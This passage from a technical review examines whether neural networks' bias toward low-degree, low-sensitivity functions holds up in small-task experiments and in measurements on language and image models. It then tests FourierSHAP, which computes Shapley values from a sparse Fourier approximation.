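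1. Draw b random strings of n bits and form all 2^b sums of them modulo 2. Run the network on these inputs only.
2. Compute the Fourier expansion of the resulting outputs. Each of its 2^b coefficients is the sum of a whole bucket of the network's own coefficients.
3. Add the absolute values of these sums to the loss.
4. Draw new strings at the next step, so that the buckets change.

Two large coefficients with opposite signs can cancel if they fall into the same bucket, so the buckets have to change. With 25 important terms and b = 10, a given term shares a bucket with another important one in at most about 2 per cent of steps.

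On the ten-bit targets, training with the exact penalty recovered all five terms from the same 200 examples, and HashWH came closer to doing so as b increased. The examples were therefore enough to identify the target for a learner that assumes sparsity. The ordinary network failed because it generalized differently to inputs outside the training set.

The penalty also helped on four real datasets with 13 to 236 features. Three record how mutations affect a protein, and the fourth comes from tuning programs for graphics processors. The penalised networks predicted held-out data better than ordinary networks, tree ensembles and other standard methods on nearly every dataset and training-set size, which ranged from 40 to 2,000 examples.

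One protein dataset, Entacmaea, covers all 8,192 combinations of its 13 features, so Gorji and colleagues could compute the true Fourier spectrum. Among the 100 largest coefficients, the weight at degrees three and four was comparable to the weight at degree one. They then fitted a sparse Fourier function to a training sample and deleted its terms. Deleting the terms with the smallest coefficients first hurt predictions less than deleting the highest-degree terms first. The same was true of the graphics-processor data. So the functions behind real data can have high-degree terms that matter, and a network biased towards low degree may miss them.

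### The lowest-degree function that fits

Suppose the target is x1x2, but x1 equals 1 in every training example. The data then can't distinguish x1x2 from x2. Every function of these two features that fits the data has the form

(1 − α)·x2 + α·x1x2.

The lowest-degree choice is α = 0. Minimizing the sum of squared coefficients, regardless of degree, gives α = ½.

*Generalization on the Unseen, Logic Reasoning and Degree Curriculum* (Abbe, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) calls α the leakage. One transformer, in which every position can attend to every other, learned x2 with negligible leakage. Its output doesn't depend on x1, so x1 has no influence. In the process that generated the data, both features have influence 1.

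At the input x1 = −1, x2 = 1, the process gives −1, and each feature has a Shapley value of −½. The network returns +1, with a Shapley value of 0 for x1 and 1 for x2. Both sets of values are correct, but they describe different functions. For example, x2 could be a blood test result, and x1 could record whether the patient takes a drug that reverses the result's meaning. If a hospital's past patients never took the drug, a network trained on their data will ignore it. A relevance calculation will correctly show that the network ignores the drug, but the drug still matters for patients.

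If an explanation method fills in missing features from the training data, x1 gets a Shapley value of zero on an input with x1 = 1, even if the network did learn x1x2. Filling in missing features with uniform random values would reveal the network's dependence on x1, as with the boat classifier.

*Learning to Reason with Neural Networks* (Abbe, Bengio and colleagues, 2022) reported the first experiments of this kind. In one task with 11 bits, the first three bits select a window of up to three later bits, and the label is the majority within that window. The researchers fixed one bit at 1 during training, let it vary during testing, and measured half the mean squared error. If the network learns the lowest-degree fit, this error equals the fixed bit's influence on the target. For example, bit 6 lies in three of the eight windows, and flipping one bit in a window of three changes the majority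 half the time, so the predicted error is 3/16. A fully connected network and a transformer both came close to the predicted errors for all eight bits tested. An MLP-Mixer followed the same pattern with larger errors, because it also used products that contain the fixed bit.

The 2024 paper withholds larger parts of the input space. The transformer was trained on the target x1x2 with 15 inputs and no examples in which both x1 and x2 were −1. It learned a function very close to x1 + x2 − 1, which matches the target on all the training data but gives −3 on the withheld inputs, where the correct value is 1.

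Abbe and colleagues also use the majority of three voters to illustrate the rule. If the first two voters never both vote −1 in training, the lowest-degree fit is

½ (x1 + x2 + 2x3 − x1x3 − x2x3),

which has degree 2 instead of 3. Turning this score into a decision by its sign gives x3's vote unless x1 and x2 are both +1. The influences are then ¼, ¼ and ¾, although in the true majority each voter has influence ½. The network would treat the third voter as three times as important as each of the others, solely because of a gap in the data. (The decision has degree 3 again, with a tail weight of 1/16 above degree 2, compared with ¼ for the true majority.)

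The paper proves the rule for random features models, which are wide networks where only the output weights are trained. On average, a random neuron's squared coefficient on a degree-k product shrinks like n^(−k), so fitting a high-degree term takes large output weights. Gradient descent from zero finds the smallest weights that fit. The proof requires a target that depends on few features. It also requires a suitable activation function, which is the function each neuron applies to its summed input. Squaring, for example, is unsuitable because it doesn't favour degree one over degree two.

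### Where the rule leaks

Fully connected networks with four hidden layers learned only a leaky version of the lowest-degree fit, and large learning rates could increase the leakage. Transformers with a causal mask, in which each position attends only to earlier ones, depended on where the relevant bits were. Abbe and colleagues trained such transformers on 16 inputs, with a product of two bits as the target and one of the two fixed at 1:

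| Bits in the product | Fixed bit | Leakage without position information | Leakage with position information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st and 2nd | 1st | 0.55 | 0.17 |
| 1st and 2nd | 2nd | −0.02 | 0.02 |
| 15th and 16th | 15th | 0.06 | 0.00 |
| 15th and 16th | 16th | 0.47 | 0.01 |
| 3rd and 9th | 3rd | 0.15 | 0.01 |

In two of these placements the leakage is close to ½, as it would be if training favored neither degree. Thresholding the score magnifies small differences around ½. With a leakage of 0.47, the output always has the sign of the free bit, so the fixed bit has no influence on the decision. With a leakage of 0.55, the output has the sign of the full product, and both bits have influence 1.

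The order of the training data can also lead a network to learn a high-degree function. Abbe and colleagues trained a fully connected network on the parity of 30 bits, starting with inputs with at most one −1, then at most two, and so on. At each stage, the lowest-degree fit is only slightly more complex than at the previous one. The network learned the full parity, but the same network failed without the ordering, even with 100,000 examples.

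Inputs with more than two values weaken the rule further. Pushkin, Berthier and Abbe (2024), in *On the Minimal Degree Bias in Generalization on the Unseen*, repeated the x1x2 experiment with inputs that can be −1, 0 or 1, keeping at least one of x1 and x2 equal to 1 in training. The linear function x1 + x2 − 1 still fits, but a transformer learned something very close to

½ (x1 + x2 − x1² + x1x2 − x2² + x1²x2²).

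This polynomial has degree four, and on these inputs it returns the smaller of x1 and x2. That is a simple function by everyday standards, so the result may reflect a different kind of simplicity. Unlike the linear function, the polynomial makes the two features interact. A lower learning rate didn't bring back the linear solution, although that run had not settled after six million steps.

For random features models, Pushkin and colleagues prove that the rule holds again if the values are coded as evenly spaced points on a circle in the complex plane, a generalisation of ±1 coding. With ordinary numbers as inputs, some of these models learned a linear function when a constant would have been enough. Whether a categorical feature falls under the rule can therefore depend on how its values are coded.

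### Transformers and LSTMs

In *Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions*, Bhattamishra, Patel and colleagues (2022) compared transformers with LSTMs on functions that depend on only a few inputs. An LSTM is a recurrent network, the type most language models used before transformers. It reads its input one symbol at a time and updates a running memory.

One target was the parity of 4 unknown bits out of 40. With 30,000 training examples, transformers generalised well. LSTMs fitted the training set perfectly but stayed near 50 per cent accuracy on new inputs, no better than guessing. The researchers then flipped 5 to 20 per cent of the training labels. The transformers still reached perfect accuracy on clean test data, and their training accuracy levelled off at the share of correct labels, so they ignored the wrong ones. (Some began to fit the wrong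 labels after much longer training.) On ten random functions of 5 bits out of 50, with 10 per cent of labels flipped, transformers generalised perfectly every time, while LSTMs stayed below 75 per cent accuracy.

The result was reversed on the parity of all 40 bits. LSTMs learned it easily, since they need to store only one bit as they read the input, while transformers had difficulty fitting even the training data.

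Both architectures also trained on 1,000 strings of 40 bits with random labels, which they could only memorize. The average sensitivity of both rose during training. Once they had fitted every label, the transformers had lower sensitivity than the LSTMs.

The parity of 4 bits has no weight below degree four, so the transformers' success on it isn't evidence of a bias towards degree one or two. Their success fits better with a bias towards functions of few features, or towards low total influence, which is 4 here out of a possible 40. Bhattamishra and colleagues deny that low sensitivity explains the success, and say that the reason LSTMs overfit is unclear. But the transformers overfitted in every run with 1,000 examples, and they failed to generalise well when 5 bits out of 100 were relevant.

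Noise in the inputs has a different effect from noise in the labels. If the true function is the AND of two features and each recorded value is wrong with probability 0.3, then when both features are recorded as true, the probability that both really are true is only 0.49. The best prediction is therefore always "false", and neither feature is relevant to it. Random flips shrink high-degree terms most, so the best predictor from noisy inputs tends to be simpler than the true function.

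In *Trapped by simplicity*, Peters, Deng and colleagues (2026) trained transformers and LSTMs on noisy inputs and tested them on clean ones. Parity and majority over an odd number of bits are special cases, because the true function is also the best predictor from noisy inputs. Transformers learned sparse versions of both, and on majorities of 5 bits the median transformer beat the best of 300 LSTMs. But on 3,200 random functions of 5 to 8 bits, transformers usually failed to find the true function, although their predictions on noisy data were nearly optimal.

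To separate the effect of the noise from the network's own bias, Peters and colleagues constructed a target for which the true function and a much simpler one predict noisy data almost equally well. The transformers learned the simpler one. When the researchers added a loss term that rewards sensitivity, transformers learned the true function, but only when the term's strength was within a narrow range. For this target, the networks' preference for low sensitivity determined which features they used.

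### Is gradient descent the cause?

Valle-Pérez and co-workers found that networks with random weights favoured simple functions before any training. If random weights compute one function a thousand times as often as another, and both fit the training data, then drawing weights at random until some set fits will produce the first function a thousand times as often as the second. Mingard and co-workers, whom Bhattamishra and colleagues cite, later found that gradient descent reaches functions with approximately the same probabilities as this random search, for a range of architectures and datasets.

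Bhattamishra and colleagues applied the idea to sequence models. With weights drawn uniformly between −10 and 10, untrained transformers had far lower sensitivity than untrained LSTMs on strings of 20 bits. With the small starting weights used in practice, both had low sensitivity, though transformers had somewhat lower sensitivity than LSTMs.

Teney, Nicolicioiu and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Redshift*, trace the bias to particular components. They evaluated random networks on a grid of two-dimensional inputs and measured the frequencies in the outputs and two other kinds of complexity. Networks with ReLU neurons gave smooth, low-frequency functions at every depth and weight size they tried. With tanh, Gaussian or sine neurons, complexity rose sharply as the weights grew or the network became deeper. Residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, kept complexity low for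 all types of neuron. Layer normalisation removed the effect of weight size, and width made no difference. Yang and Salman's calculation for two-valued inputs also suggests that complexity rises in deep erf networks with large weights.

These differences remained after training. In one test, the label depended on a sum of integers modulo 10, 7 or 4, with a smaller modulus making the target change more rapidly. ReLU networks could fit the training data in all three versions but generalised only when the modulus was 10. Some networks with other activation functions solved all three versions after the researchers tuned a factor that scales the input to each neuron.

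In a second test, Teney and colleagues placed a coloured band next to images of handwritten digits, so that both the colour and the digit predicted the label. Networks with a small scaling factor on their neurons' inputs relied on the colour, and those with an intermediate factor relied more on the digit. The relevant features therefore depended on this factor, even though the data and training method were the same.

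Further evidence against gradient descent as the main cause comes from Chiang and co-workers, who found that networks fitted without gradients can generalise as well as those trained with them. Teney and colleagues reproduced this with a standard network but not with one they had designed to have no preference among frequencies. They also took an architecture biased towards simple functions and started gradient descent from weights that encode a complex one, but training still didn't end at a complex solution.

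Training still matters. In Gorji and colleagues' experiment, changing the loss changed the final spectrum of the same architecture. In Abbe and colleagues' experiments, the learning rate changed the leakage, and the order of the examples determined whether a network learned a 30-bit parity. Teney and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't refute earlier work on the biases of gradient descent, and that how the two sources interact is unclear. A reasonable reading is that architecture and starting weights make some functions much easier to reach, while the data and the training procedure determine how far the network moves from them.

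Low-degree networks are equally convenient for computing relevance regardless of why they are low-degree, but the cause matters for predicting which networks will be. If the cause is largely ReLU neurons and layer normalisation, then "trained by gradient descent" is too broad a description of the networks the proposal covers.

(The low-degree property of random networks can also be weak. *Random Spiking Neural Networks are Stable and Spectrally Simple* (2025), which studies networks whose neurons communicate in pulses, calls a function simple if most of its weight lies at degrees that grow more slowly than the number of inputs. With 1,000 inputs, a degree of about 30 would be in keeping with this definition, which is far too high for listing coefficients.)

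### Tasks that need less simplicity

If activation functions control the bias, one can search for better activation functions. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (Teney, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) represents the activation function as a curve through about 50 adjustable points. An inner loop trains a network with a fixed curve, and an outer loop adjusts the curve to improve accuracy on held-out data.

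The search hardly improved image classification. Starting from ReLU, it arrived at a smooth variant very similar to GELU, which is already widely used. But when the network had to predict the digit in the same images as a number instead of choosing among ten classes, irregular activation functions did clearly better, and the more accurate networks computed more complex functions.

The researchers also tested 16 tabular datasets, a kind of data to which people often apply SHAP. Ordinary ReLU networks generally did worse than decision trees, and learned activation functions closed the gap. The best level of complexity was low on a dataset of credit-card defaults and much higher on some others. If developers adopt learned activation functions for their accuracy, the resulting networks may be harder to approximate with low-degree terms.

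*A Fourier perspective on the learning dynamics of neural networks* (Ricci, Merger and Goldt, 2026) finds a similar progression from simple to complex for images. It uses the ordinary Fourier transform of a picture, which separates the strength of each wave (amplitude) from its position (phase). Simple networks first relied on amplitudes, which reflect correlations between pairs of pixels, and then on phases, which encode edges and correlations among more pixels.

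In their theoretical model, learning from phases alone is hard if the inputs have no preferred directions, because gradient descent then needs more than about N³ steps for inputs of dimension N. Natural images have much stronger low frequencies than high ones, and Ricci and colleagues prove that this imbalance can greatly speed up learning, even when the amplitudes are the same in every class and so can't distinguish the classes. Simulations with deep networks on ImageNet confirmed this interaction between amplitudes and phases. As with biased two-valued inputs, the structure of the data can make complex features easy to learn. An early preference for pairwise correlations therefore doesn't imply that a trained image classifier depends only on them.

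### From small tasks to large networks

When the target is known, researchers can change one thing at a time and check every coefficient, which is how they could tell spurious terms from real ones. But these experiments can use only a small number of features. Gorji and colleagues put the practical limit for training with the exact penalty at about 20. With so few features, computing influences or Shapley values doesn't require a clever algorithm, because one can list every input.

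Small inputs also make "low degree" ambiguous. In the ten-bit experiment, a network might miss degree-five terms because five is a large number of interacting features or because it is half of all the features, and these explanations lead to very different predictions for a network with 1,000 inputs.

The number of irrelevant inputs can also change the outcome. Abbe and colleagues trained a transformer on the product of four bits with one fixed at 1. With only those four inputs, the network almost recovered the true product. With a few extra inputs that were irrelevant to the target, it instead learned the product of the three free bits. A test with only four inputs would have suggested the opposite conclusion about the bias.

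Most of these experiments also use independent, uniformly random bits, which real text and images don't resemble. Transformers ended up less sensitive than LSTMs on random bits, but they did not consistently do so when Bhattamishra and colleagues trained both architectures to classify the sentiment of film reviews. Both again became more sensitive as training went on.

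## Measurements of degree and sensitivity in trained models

A prompt of 256 tokens (words or pieces of words) has about 10^77 subsets, far too many to compute a language model's full spectrum. There is also no known target function to compare the model with. Researchers have therefore used substitutes. One is to disturb the whole input slightly and measure how much the output changes. Another is to mask ten words or image regions in every possible combination, which gives a complete spectrum for a very small part of the model's behaviour.

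### Noise stability

Haris, Zhang and Yoshida (2026), in *Noise Stability of Transformer Models*, disturb the whole input. Let X be a list of independent Gaussian numbers and let

Y = ρX + √(1 − ρ²) · Z,

where Z is fresh Gaussian noise and ρ lies between 0 and 1. Y is a noisy copy of X, and the noise gets weaker as ρ approaches 1. The noise stability of a function f is the average of f(X)·f(Y). It is the continuous relative of noise sensitivity, from which Zhao derives a tail bound for two-valued inputs.

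For Gaussian inputs, Hermite polynomials take the place of products of distinct inputs. They can contain powers, so even a function of a single number can have degree 15. Noise multiplies the contribution of degree k by ρ^k. If W_k is the squared weight at degree k, then

stability = Σ ρ^k · W_k.

Scale f so that its total squared weight is 1, and suppose its stability is at least 1 − δ. Let t be the weight at degree T and above. The weight below degree T adds at most 1 − t to the stability, and the rest adds at most ρ^T · t. So

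1 − δ ≤ 1 − t + ρ^T · t, and therefore t ≤ δ/(1 − ρ^T).

For example, a stability of 0.98 at ρ = 0.9 limits the weight at degree 15 and above to 2.5 per cent. (In the paper's main text, the logarithm in the corresponding lemma has its sign reversed, which makes the required degree negative. The proof in the appendix gives the formula above.)

Haris and colleagues apply the bound to four language models with inputs of 256 tokens. They compare it with an older bound, which divides the total influence by the degree.

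| Model | Tail bound from total influence | Tail bound from noise stability | Most the second tail could add to total influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.003 | 0.0005 | 0.13 |
| BERT | 0.04 | 0.02 | 5.1 |
| RoBERTa | 0.19 | 0.02 | 5.1 |
| Gemma | 0.043 | 0.0157 | 4.0 |

The paper's caption calls the bounds percentages, but its lemma defines them as fractions of the total squared weight, so 0.02 means 2 per cent. The last column multiplies the stability bound by 256 because a term counts towards total influence once for every token in it. A tail of 2 per cent could therefore have five times the total influence of a function that copies a single bit.

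These figures are upper limits inferred from Gaussian noise, not measured spectra. Haris and colleagues don't report the ρ or the number of samples they used. The cut-off is also too high to help an algorithm that lists coefficients, because 256 two-valued inputs have about 4 × 10^22 products of degree 14 or less.

A more serious problem is the constant term. A function that always returns the same number is perfectly stable, so high stability may only mean that the output hardly varies. Setting T = 1 in the formula limits the total non-constant weight to δ/(1 − ρ). In the example above, that is 20 per cent, so at least 80 per cent of the squared weight is constant. Because 1 − ρ^15 is at most 15(1 − ρ), the non-constant weight is at most 15 times the bound at degree 15, for any ρ. For GPT-2, this limit is 0.75 per cent. All of the variation in GPT-2's output could lie at degree 15 and still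 satisfy the bound.

Subtracting the average output first would remove the constant. But then even a linear function has a stability of only ρ, and the bound at degree 15 can't fall below 1/15, or about 6.7 per cent. All four stability bounds in the table are lower than that, so they must include a large constant term, which doesn't affect which features matter.

### A few strong tokens and many weak ones

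Haris and colleagues also measured how much each token matters by its geometric influence, the average size of the output's derivative with respect to the token's embedding (the list of numbers that represents the token inside the model). In Gemma, RoBERTa and GPT-2, between 5 and 10 of the 256 tokens each had at least a tenth of the total influence.

The paper contrasts this with a limit of 1,024 from Friedgut's theorem. By that theorem, any ±1 function with total influence I agrees, on all but a share ε of inputs, with a function that depends on at most 2^(c·I/ε) features, where c is a constant. Setting ε to a tenth of I and c to 1 gives 2^10. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because a limit of 1,024 excludes nothing when there are only 256 tokens, and because no model can have more than ten tokens with a tenth of the total each.

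The measurement does show that influence is concentrated, since five such tokens account for at least half of the total. But every token had some influence, so all 256 are relevant by the strict definition. The first and last tokens were consistently the most influential. Haris and colleagues connect this with attention sinks, positions that receive a large share of a transformer's attention whatever they contain. An explanation that lists these tokens may therefore be correct about the model but give a reader little information about the text.

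Kövér and colleagues proved that transformers with random weights already tend to have low sensitivity on long inputs, so the stability does not necessarily come from training. When Haris and colleagues trained transformers on noisy parities of a few bits, stability started high and fell towards the target's value, ρ^k for a parity of k bits. The fall began well before the error on new examples dropped. A small model trained on Wikipedia text also became less stable. Adding a loss term that rewards stability prevented this and brought the model to 70 per cent accuracy in about 1,000 iterations instead of 4,000. The model had four layers and read 20 tokens at a time, so it is unclear whether the loss term would help at scale.

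### Interactions among ten words

A group at Shanghai Jiao Tong University has measured value functions instead, by masking parts of one input at a time. Ren, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Interaction Primitives*, define the interaction of a set S of words as

I(S) = Σ over sets T inside S of (−1)^(|S|−|T|) · v(T),

where v(T) is the model's output when it sees only the words in T. The output for any set of words is then the fully masked output plus all the interactions inside that set. An interaction therefore works like an AND, contributing only when all its words are present. Its order is the number of words in it.

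The highest order with a nonzero interaction equals the degree of the value function v, but this expansion otherwise differs from the Fourier expansion. For the majority of three bits at (1,1,1), v is 0, ½, 1 and 1 when zero, one, two and three bits are kept. Each single bit then has an interaction of ½, each pair has 0, and the triple has −½. In the Fourier expansion of v, all eight coefficients are nonzero, and the triple's coefficient is a third as large as a single bit's. A single interaction among ten words produces 1,024 nonzero Fourier coefficients, so a short list of interactions doesn't guarantee a short list of coefficients.

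Ren and colleagues took 1,000 sentences from a question-answering dataset, chose ten words in each, and computed all 1,024 interactions. They counted an interaction as salient if it was at least 5 per cent as large as the largest one. On average, OPT-1.3B had 29 salient interactions, Aquila-7B had 30 and LLaMA-7B had 51. High-order interactions were usually close to zero.

### What the sparsity theorem assumes

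Ren and colleagues also prove that interactions must be sparse under three conditions:

- No interaction has an order above some limit M.
- The average output rises as more words are visible.
- The average output with m′ words visible is at least (m′/m)^p times the average with m words visible, for some constant p and every m′ below m.

The first condition is that the network has exact low degree, so it can't be evidence that trained networks have low degree. Ren and colleagues defend it by arguing that an AND among 100 words would be an overfitted pattern that networks don't usually learn. In their test, M was 9 and there were ten words, so the condition excluded only one of the 1,024 interactions. The theorem's upper bound on the number of salient interactions in that test averaged between 184 and 293 for the three language models, several times the true number.

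The second condition held for 85 to 90 per cent of sentences. The sentences that did not meet it had more salient interactions, 43 to 80 on average, compared with 29 to 51 for those that did. The exponent p in the third condition was between about 0.9 and 1.5.

These two conditions concern averages over all sets of a given size, which determine the sum of the interactions at each order but not how many there are. Suppose half of all possible word pairs have the value +1 and the other half −1, and v(S) is the number of words in S plus the values of the pairs in S. The pair values cancel on average, so the average of v grows by exactly one per word. All three conditions then hold, with M = 2 and p = 1, but in a text of 1,000 words, all 499,500 pairs interact.

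Ren and colleagues deal with such cases by dividing their bound by η, the share of the interaction strength at each order that doesn't cancel. For the pairs in this example, η is zero, so the bound is infinite. Anyone using the bound must first measure the interactions to find η.

*Mathematical Principles and Experimental Discoveries of the Emergence of Symbolic Patterns* (Zhang, Ren and Lou, 2026) drops the limit on order, and with it the assumption of low degree. It keeps the second condition and adds a smoothness condition, which requires that the average gain from revealing one more part of the input change only slightly from one step to the next. The example with the pairs satisfies these conditions too, and the bound still depends on cancellation. Zhang, Ren and Lou measured an average uncancelled share of 0.38 in language models and 0.25 in image classifiers, so cancellation is substantial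 in practice but far from complete.

### Measurements from 2026

The newer work adds OR interactions, which contribute when at least one of their words is present. Without them, an OR among many words would have to be represented by many AND interactions. An input with ten parts now has 2,048 possible effects. Zhang, Ren and Lou tested language models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, image classifiers, and a classifier of three-dimensional shapes. The average number of salient effects ranged from 10 to 79 across models. The 100 largest effects predicted the outputs on all masked versions with an R² of 0.997, where 1 is perfect prediction.

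The fitting procedure favours sparsity. There are twice as many possible effects as outputs to match, so many sets of effects fit, and the procedure minimises the sum of their absolute values to select one. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) describes the same step as extracting the sparsest set. The counts therefore depend partly on the method. However, 100 effects could not reproduce 1,024 arbitrary outputs this closely, so the models' outputs must have some simple structure.

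Many of the interactions the method finds are specific to one model. In *Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference*, Lou, Yan and colleagues (2026) gave pairs of language models the same prompt and measured interactions for the same next token. Each pair shared between 2 and 22 interactions, while 58 to 78 appeared in only one of the two models. The shared interactions involved fewer words and mostly raised the token's score. The positive and negative effects of the others largely cancelled, so Lou and colleagues compared them to noise.

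Interactions that cancel in the total can still affect an explanation. If words 1 and 2 have an interaction of +1, and words 3 and 4 have an interaction of −1, the two cancel when all four words are present. But the Shapley values are ½ for each of words 1 and 2 and −½ for each of words 3 and 4.

High-order interactions also become stronger with long training. Zhang, Ren and Lou trained VGG-16, an image classifier, for 256 passes through its data. Interactions of medium and high order first weakened, then strengthened again as the network began to overfit. To test which interactions generalise beyond the training examples, the researchers trained a second network on different images. More than 70 per cent of the first-order interaction strength also appeared in the second network, but only about a third of the sixth-order strength did.

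*Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern when language models with 3 to 8 billion parameters are trained further on a specialised dataset. Roughly the first 1,000 steps removed many high-order interactions that cancelled one another. Continued training introduced new ones, and the gap between training and test error widened. The amount of high-order structure in a model can therefore depend on when training stopped.

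### Frequencies in images

Researchers have also measured how sensitive image models are to frequency in the ordinary sense, where low frequencies are gradual changes in brightness or colour across a picture and high frequencies are fine detail. In *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks*, Chang, Wang and Sun (2025) studied versions of CLIP, a model from OpenAI that matches images with text. For pairs of images from different classes, they gradually blended one frequency band of the second image into the first and recorded how much the class score changed per unit of change in the image.

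Across five datasets, the pretrained ResNet-50 version averaged 41 per cent accuracy when given only low frequencies. Adding the middle band raised this by 12 percentage points, and adding the highest band raised it by 2. The model therefore relied mainly on low frequencies for its accuracy, but the score was about twice as sensitive to a change in the highest band, which carries fine detail, as to an equally large change in the lowest. The larger ResNet-101 version gave similar results.

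After further training on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, ResNet-50 was 1.6 times as sensitive to low frequencies as to high ones, and a vision transformer was 3.2 times as sensitive. ResNet-101 was more sensitive to high frequencies, with a low-to-high ratio of 0.6. Replacing ResNet-50's ReLU neurons with smoother ones reduced its high-frequency sensitivity by about a third and left its low-frequency sensitivity almost unchanged. This agrees with the experiments on small networks in which the choice of neuron controlled the bias.

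A model's bias toward low image frequencies doesn't limit how many regions interact, because frequency and degree are different properties. For example, the product of the average brightness in ten large regions responds to low frequencies but has degree ten. A linear function that detects a fine checkerboard pattern has degree one, even though it responds only to high frequencies.

Chang and colleagues also show that simple sensitivity measures can mislead, because doubling a model's output doubles its sensitivity without making the function more complex. Dividing the low-frequency sensitivity by the high-frequency sensitivity avoids this problem. Haris and colleagues avoid it too, by comparing noise stability with the output's total squared weight, but adding a constant to the output can still distort their measure.

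The interaction experiments on image classifiers come closer to measuring degree. Zhang, Ren and Lou divided an early layer's representation of each image into 25 blocks and masked every combination of the ten most active. They never masked the other 15, so the results don't show how those blocks interact with the ten or with one another.

### How far the measurements agree

The language-model studies all found that a few tokens or interactions have large effects and many more have small ones. Results on the course of training also partly agree. In Chang and colleagues' experiments, ResNet-50's sensitivity to high frequencies first fell and then rose during training, much as high-order interactions did in the other studies. But the measurements can't be combined into one estimate of degree, because Hermite degree under Gaussian noise, the order of interactions among ten masked words, and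 frequency in an image are different quantities.

The models are also old or small by current standards. BERT, GPT-2 and RoBERTa date from 2018 and 2019, and CLIP from 2021. The largest models in the interaction studies have about 14 billion parameters, while the largest open models now have around a trillion. Lou and colleagues list as a limitation that they did not test larger models or closed frontier models. Zhang, Ren and Lou found that the number of salient interactions stayed roughly stable in models from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, which is some reason to expect the same in larger models. However, most of these language studies measure only the score of a single next token. Current models often write long chains of reasoning before they answer, and none of these studies measures how the final answer depends on the prompt through such a chain.

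## Tests of Shapley values computed from a Fourier approximation

Even if degree could be measured reliably, we would still need to test whether an algorithm that relies on low degree gives correct explanations. The most direct test is in *SHAP values via sparse Fourier representation* (Gorji, Amrollahi and Krause, 2025), the final version of the paper that proposes using spectral bias to compute SHAP values. Its algorithm, FourierSHAP, runs the model on chosen inputs to find the model's k largest Fourier terms, then computes Shapley values from those terms without running the model again.

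### Finding the terms

The search for terms comes from earlier work by Amrollahi and co-workers. It needs on the order of n·k runs of the model for a function with k nonzero terms on n features, or about k·d·log n if every term also has a low degree d. With 236 features, 1,000 terms and degree 5, that is 236,000 runs without the degree limit and about 39,000 with it, ignoring constants. The search is feasible because the function is sparse, and low degree reduces the number of runs by a further factor of about six in this example.

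A trained network won't have exactly k terms. The search then returns an approximation with on the order of k terms, whose squared error is within a constant factor of the smallest possible with k terms. The paper's printed inequality compares the result with the truncated function instead of the original, which would make the error zero. If a network has many small terms, as a majority vote does, even the best k may fit it poorly.

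### The Shapley value of one product

FourierSHAP fills in missing features from a background dataset D, as SHAP usually does. For each row b of D, it uses hybrid inputs that take some values from the input x and the rest from b.

Take a single product of features and a single row b, and let m be the number of features in the product on which x and b differ. Changing any one of these m features from its value in b to its value in x reverses the sign of the product. Changing any other feature does nothing. The m features therefore have identical effects, and Shapley values give identical features equal shares. The shares must also add up to the total change from b to x, so each of the m features gets

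(product at x − product at b) / m.

If m is odd, the product has opposite signs at x and b, so each share is 2/m times the product at x. If m is even, the product is the same at both, so every share is zero. Gorji and colleagues reach an equivalent formula by a longer counting argument. The formula replaces a sum over all 2^(n−1) sets without the feature.

For the product x1x2 at the input (1, 1), there are four possible background rows:

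| Background row | Product at that row | Share of x1 | Share of x2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, −1) | −1 | 0 | 2 |
| (−1, 1) | −1 | 2 | 0 |
| (−1, −1) | 1 | 0 | 0 |

In the last row, revealing x1 first changes the product from 1 to −1, and revealing it second changes the product from −1 to 1, so the two contributions cancel.

If the background contains all four rows equally often, each feature has a Shapley value of ½, which matches the formula for uniform random values. If it contains (1, −1) three times and (−1, 1) once, the values are ½ for x1 and 1½ for x2. If the two features always agree in the background, both values are zero, although the product depends on both features.

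To get the Shapley values of the whole model, FourierSHAP multiplies each product's shares by its Fourier coefficient, adds them up over the k terms and averages over the rows. Each combination of a term and a row requires comparing at most n features, so the Shapley values of all n features take on the order of

n · |D| · k

operations. With 40 features, 100 rows and 1,000 terms, that is 4 million simple operations, which a graphics processor can carry out in parallel. A product of d features really needs only d comparisons, and one of Gorji and colleagues' implementations makes use of this. But the formula works at any degree, so a single-term function such as parity is easy to explain this way.

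### Exact expansions of decision trees

For a decision tree whose structure is known, the search is unnecessary. A tree that first asks about x1 can be written as

½(1 + x1) · (branch for x1 = 1) + ½(1 − x1) · (branch for x1 = −1),

because one of the two factors is always 1 and the other 0. Each branch is a smaller tree, so the same step applies again until only numbers remain. Suppose a tree returns 0 if x1 = −1, and otherwise returns 4 or 2 depending on whether x2 is 1 or −1. The branch for x1 = 1 is 3 + x2, so the tree is

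½(1 + x1)(3 + x2) = ½(3 + 3x1 + x2 + x1x2).

Each product contains only features from a single path through the tree, so the degree is at most the tree's depth. An ensemble's expansion is the sum or average of its trees' expansions.

Gorji and colleagues tested this on random forests of 20 trees, with depths from 3 to 8. They compared FourierSHAP with TreeSHAP, an established method that computes exact values for trees in polynomial time, and with three faster versions of TreeSHAP. FourierSHAP was the fastest in most settings. Its lead shrank for deeper trees and more features, as expected, since the limit on the number of terms rises from 1,280 at depth 3 to 1.3 million at depth 8. In the main text, the researchers call the values identical to TreeSHAP's, but according to the appendix, they first dropped some small terms, and the values then matched with an R² of at least 0.99.

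This result is useful for work with tree ensembles, but trees of bounded depth have low Fourier degree by construction, so it isn't evidence about gradient descent.

### Tests that only query the model

In the tests closer to the proposal, FourierSHAP could only run the model. These covered four models, two of them neural networks:

| Dataset | Two-valued features | Original variables | Sets of original variables | Model |
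|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entacmaea | 13 | 13 protein sites | 8,192 | Network, three hidden layers of 300 units |
| SGEMM | 40 | 14 program settings | 16,384 | Network, three hidden layers of 300 units |
| GB1 | 80 | 4 protein sites | 16 | Random forest |
| avGFP | 236 | 236 protein sites | about 10^71 | 10 boosted trees |

The first test measured how well the Fourier approximation predicted each model's output on uniformly random inputs. Larger values of k gave a better R² and took proportionally longer. The fit eventually became perfect for the trees, but deeper trees needed more terms.

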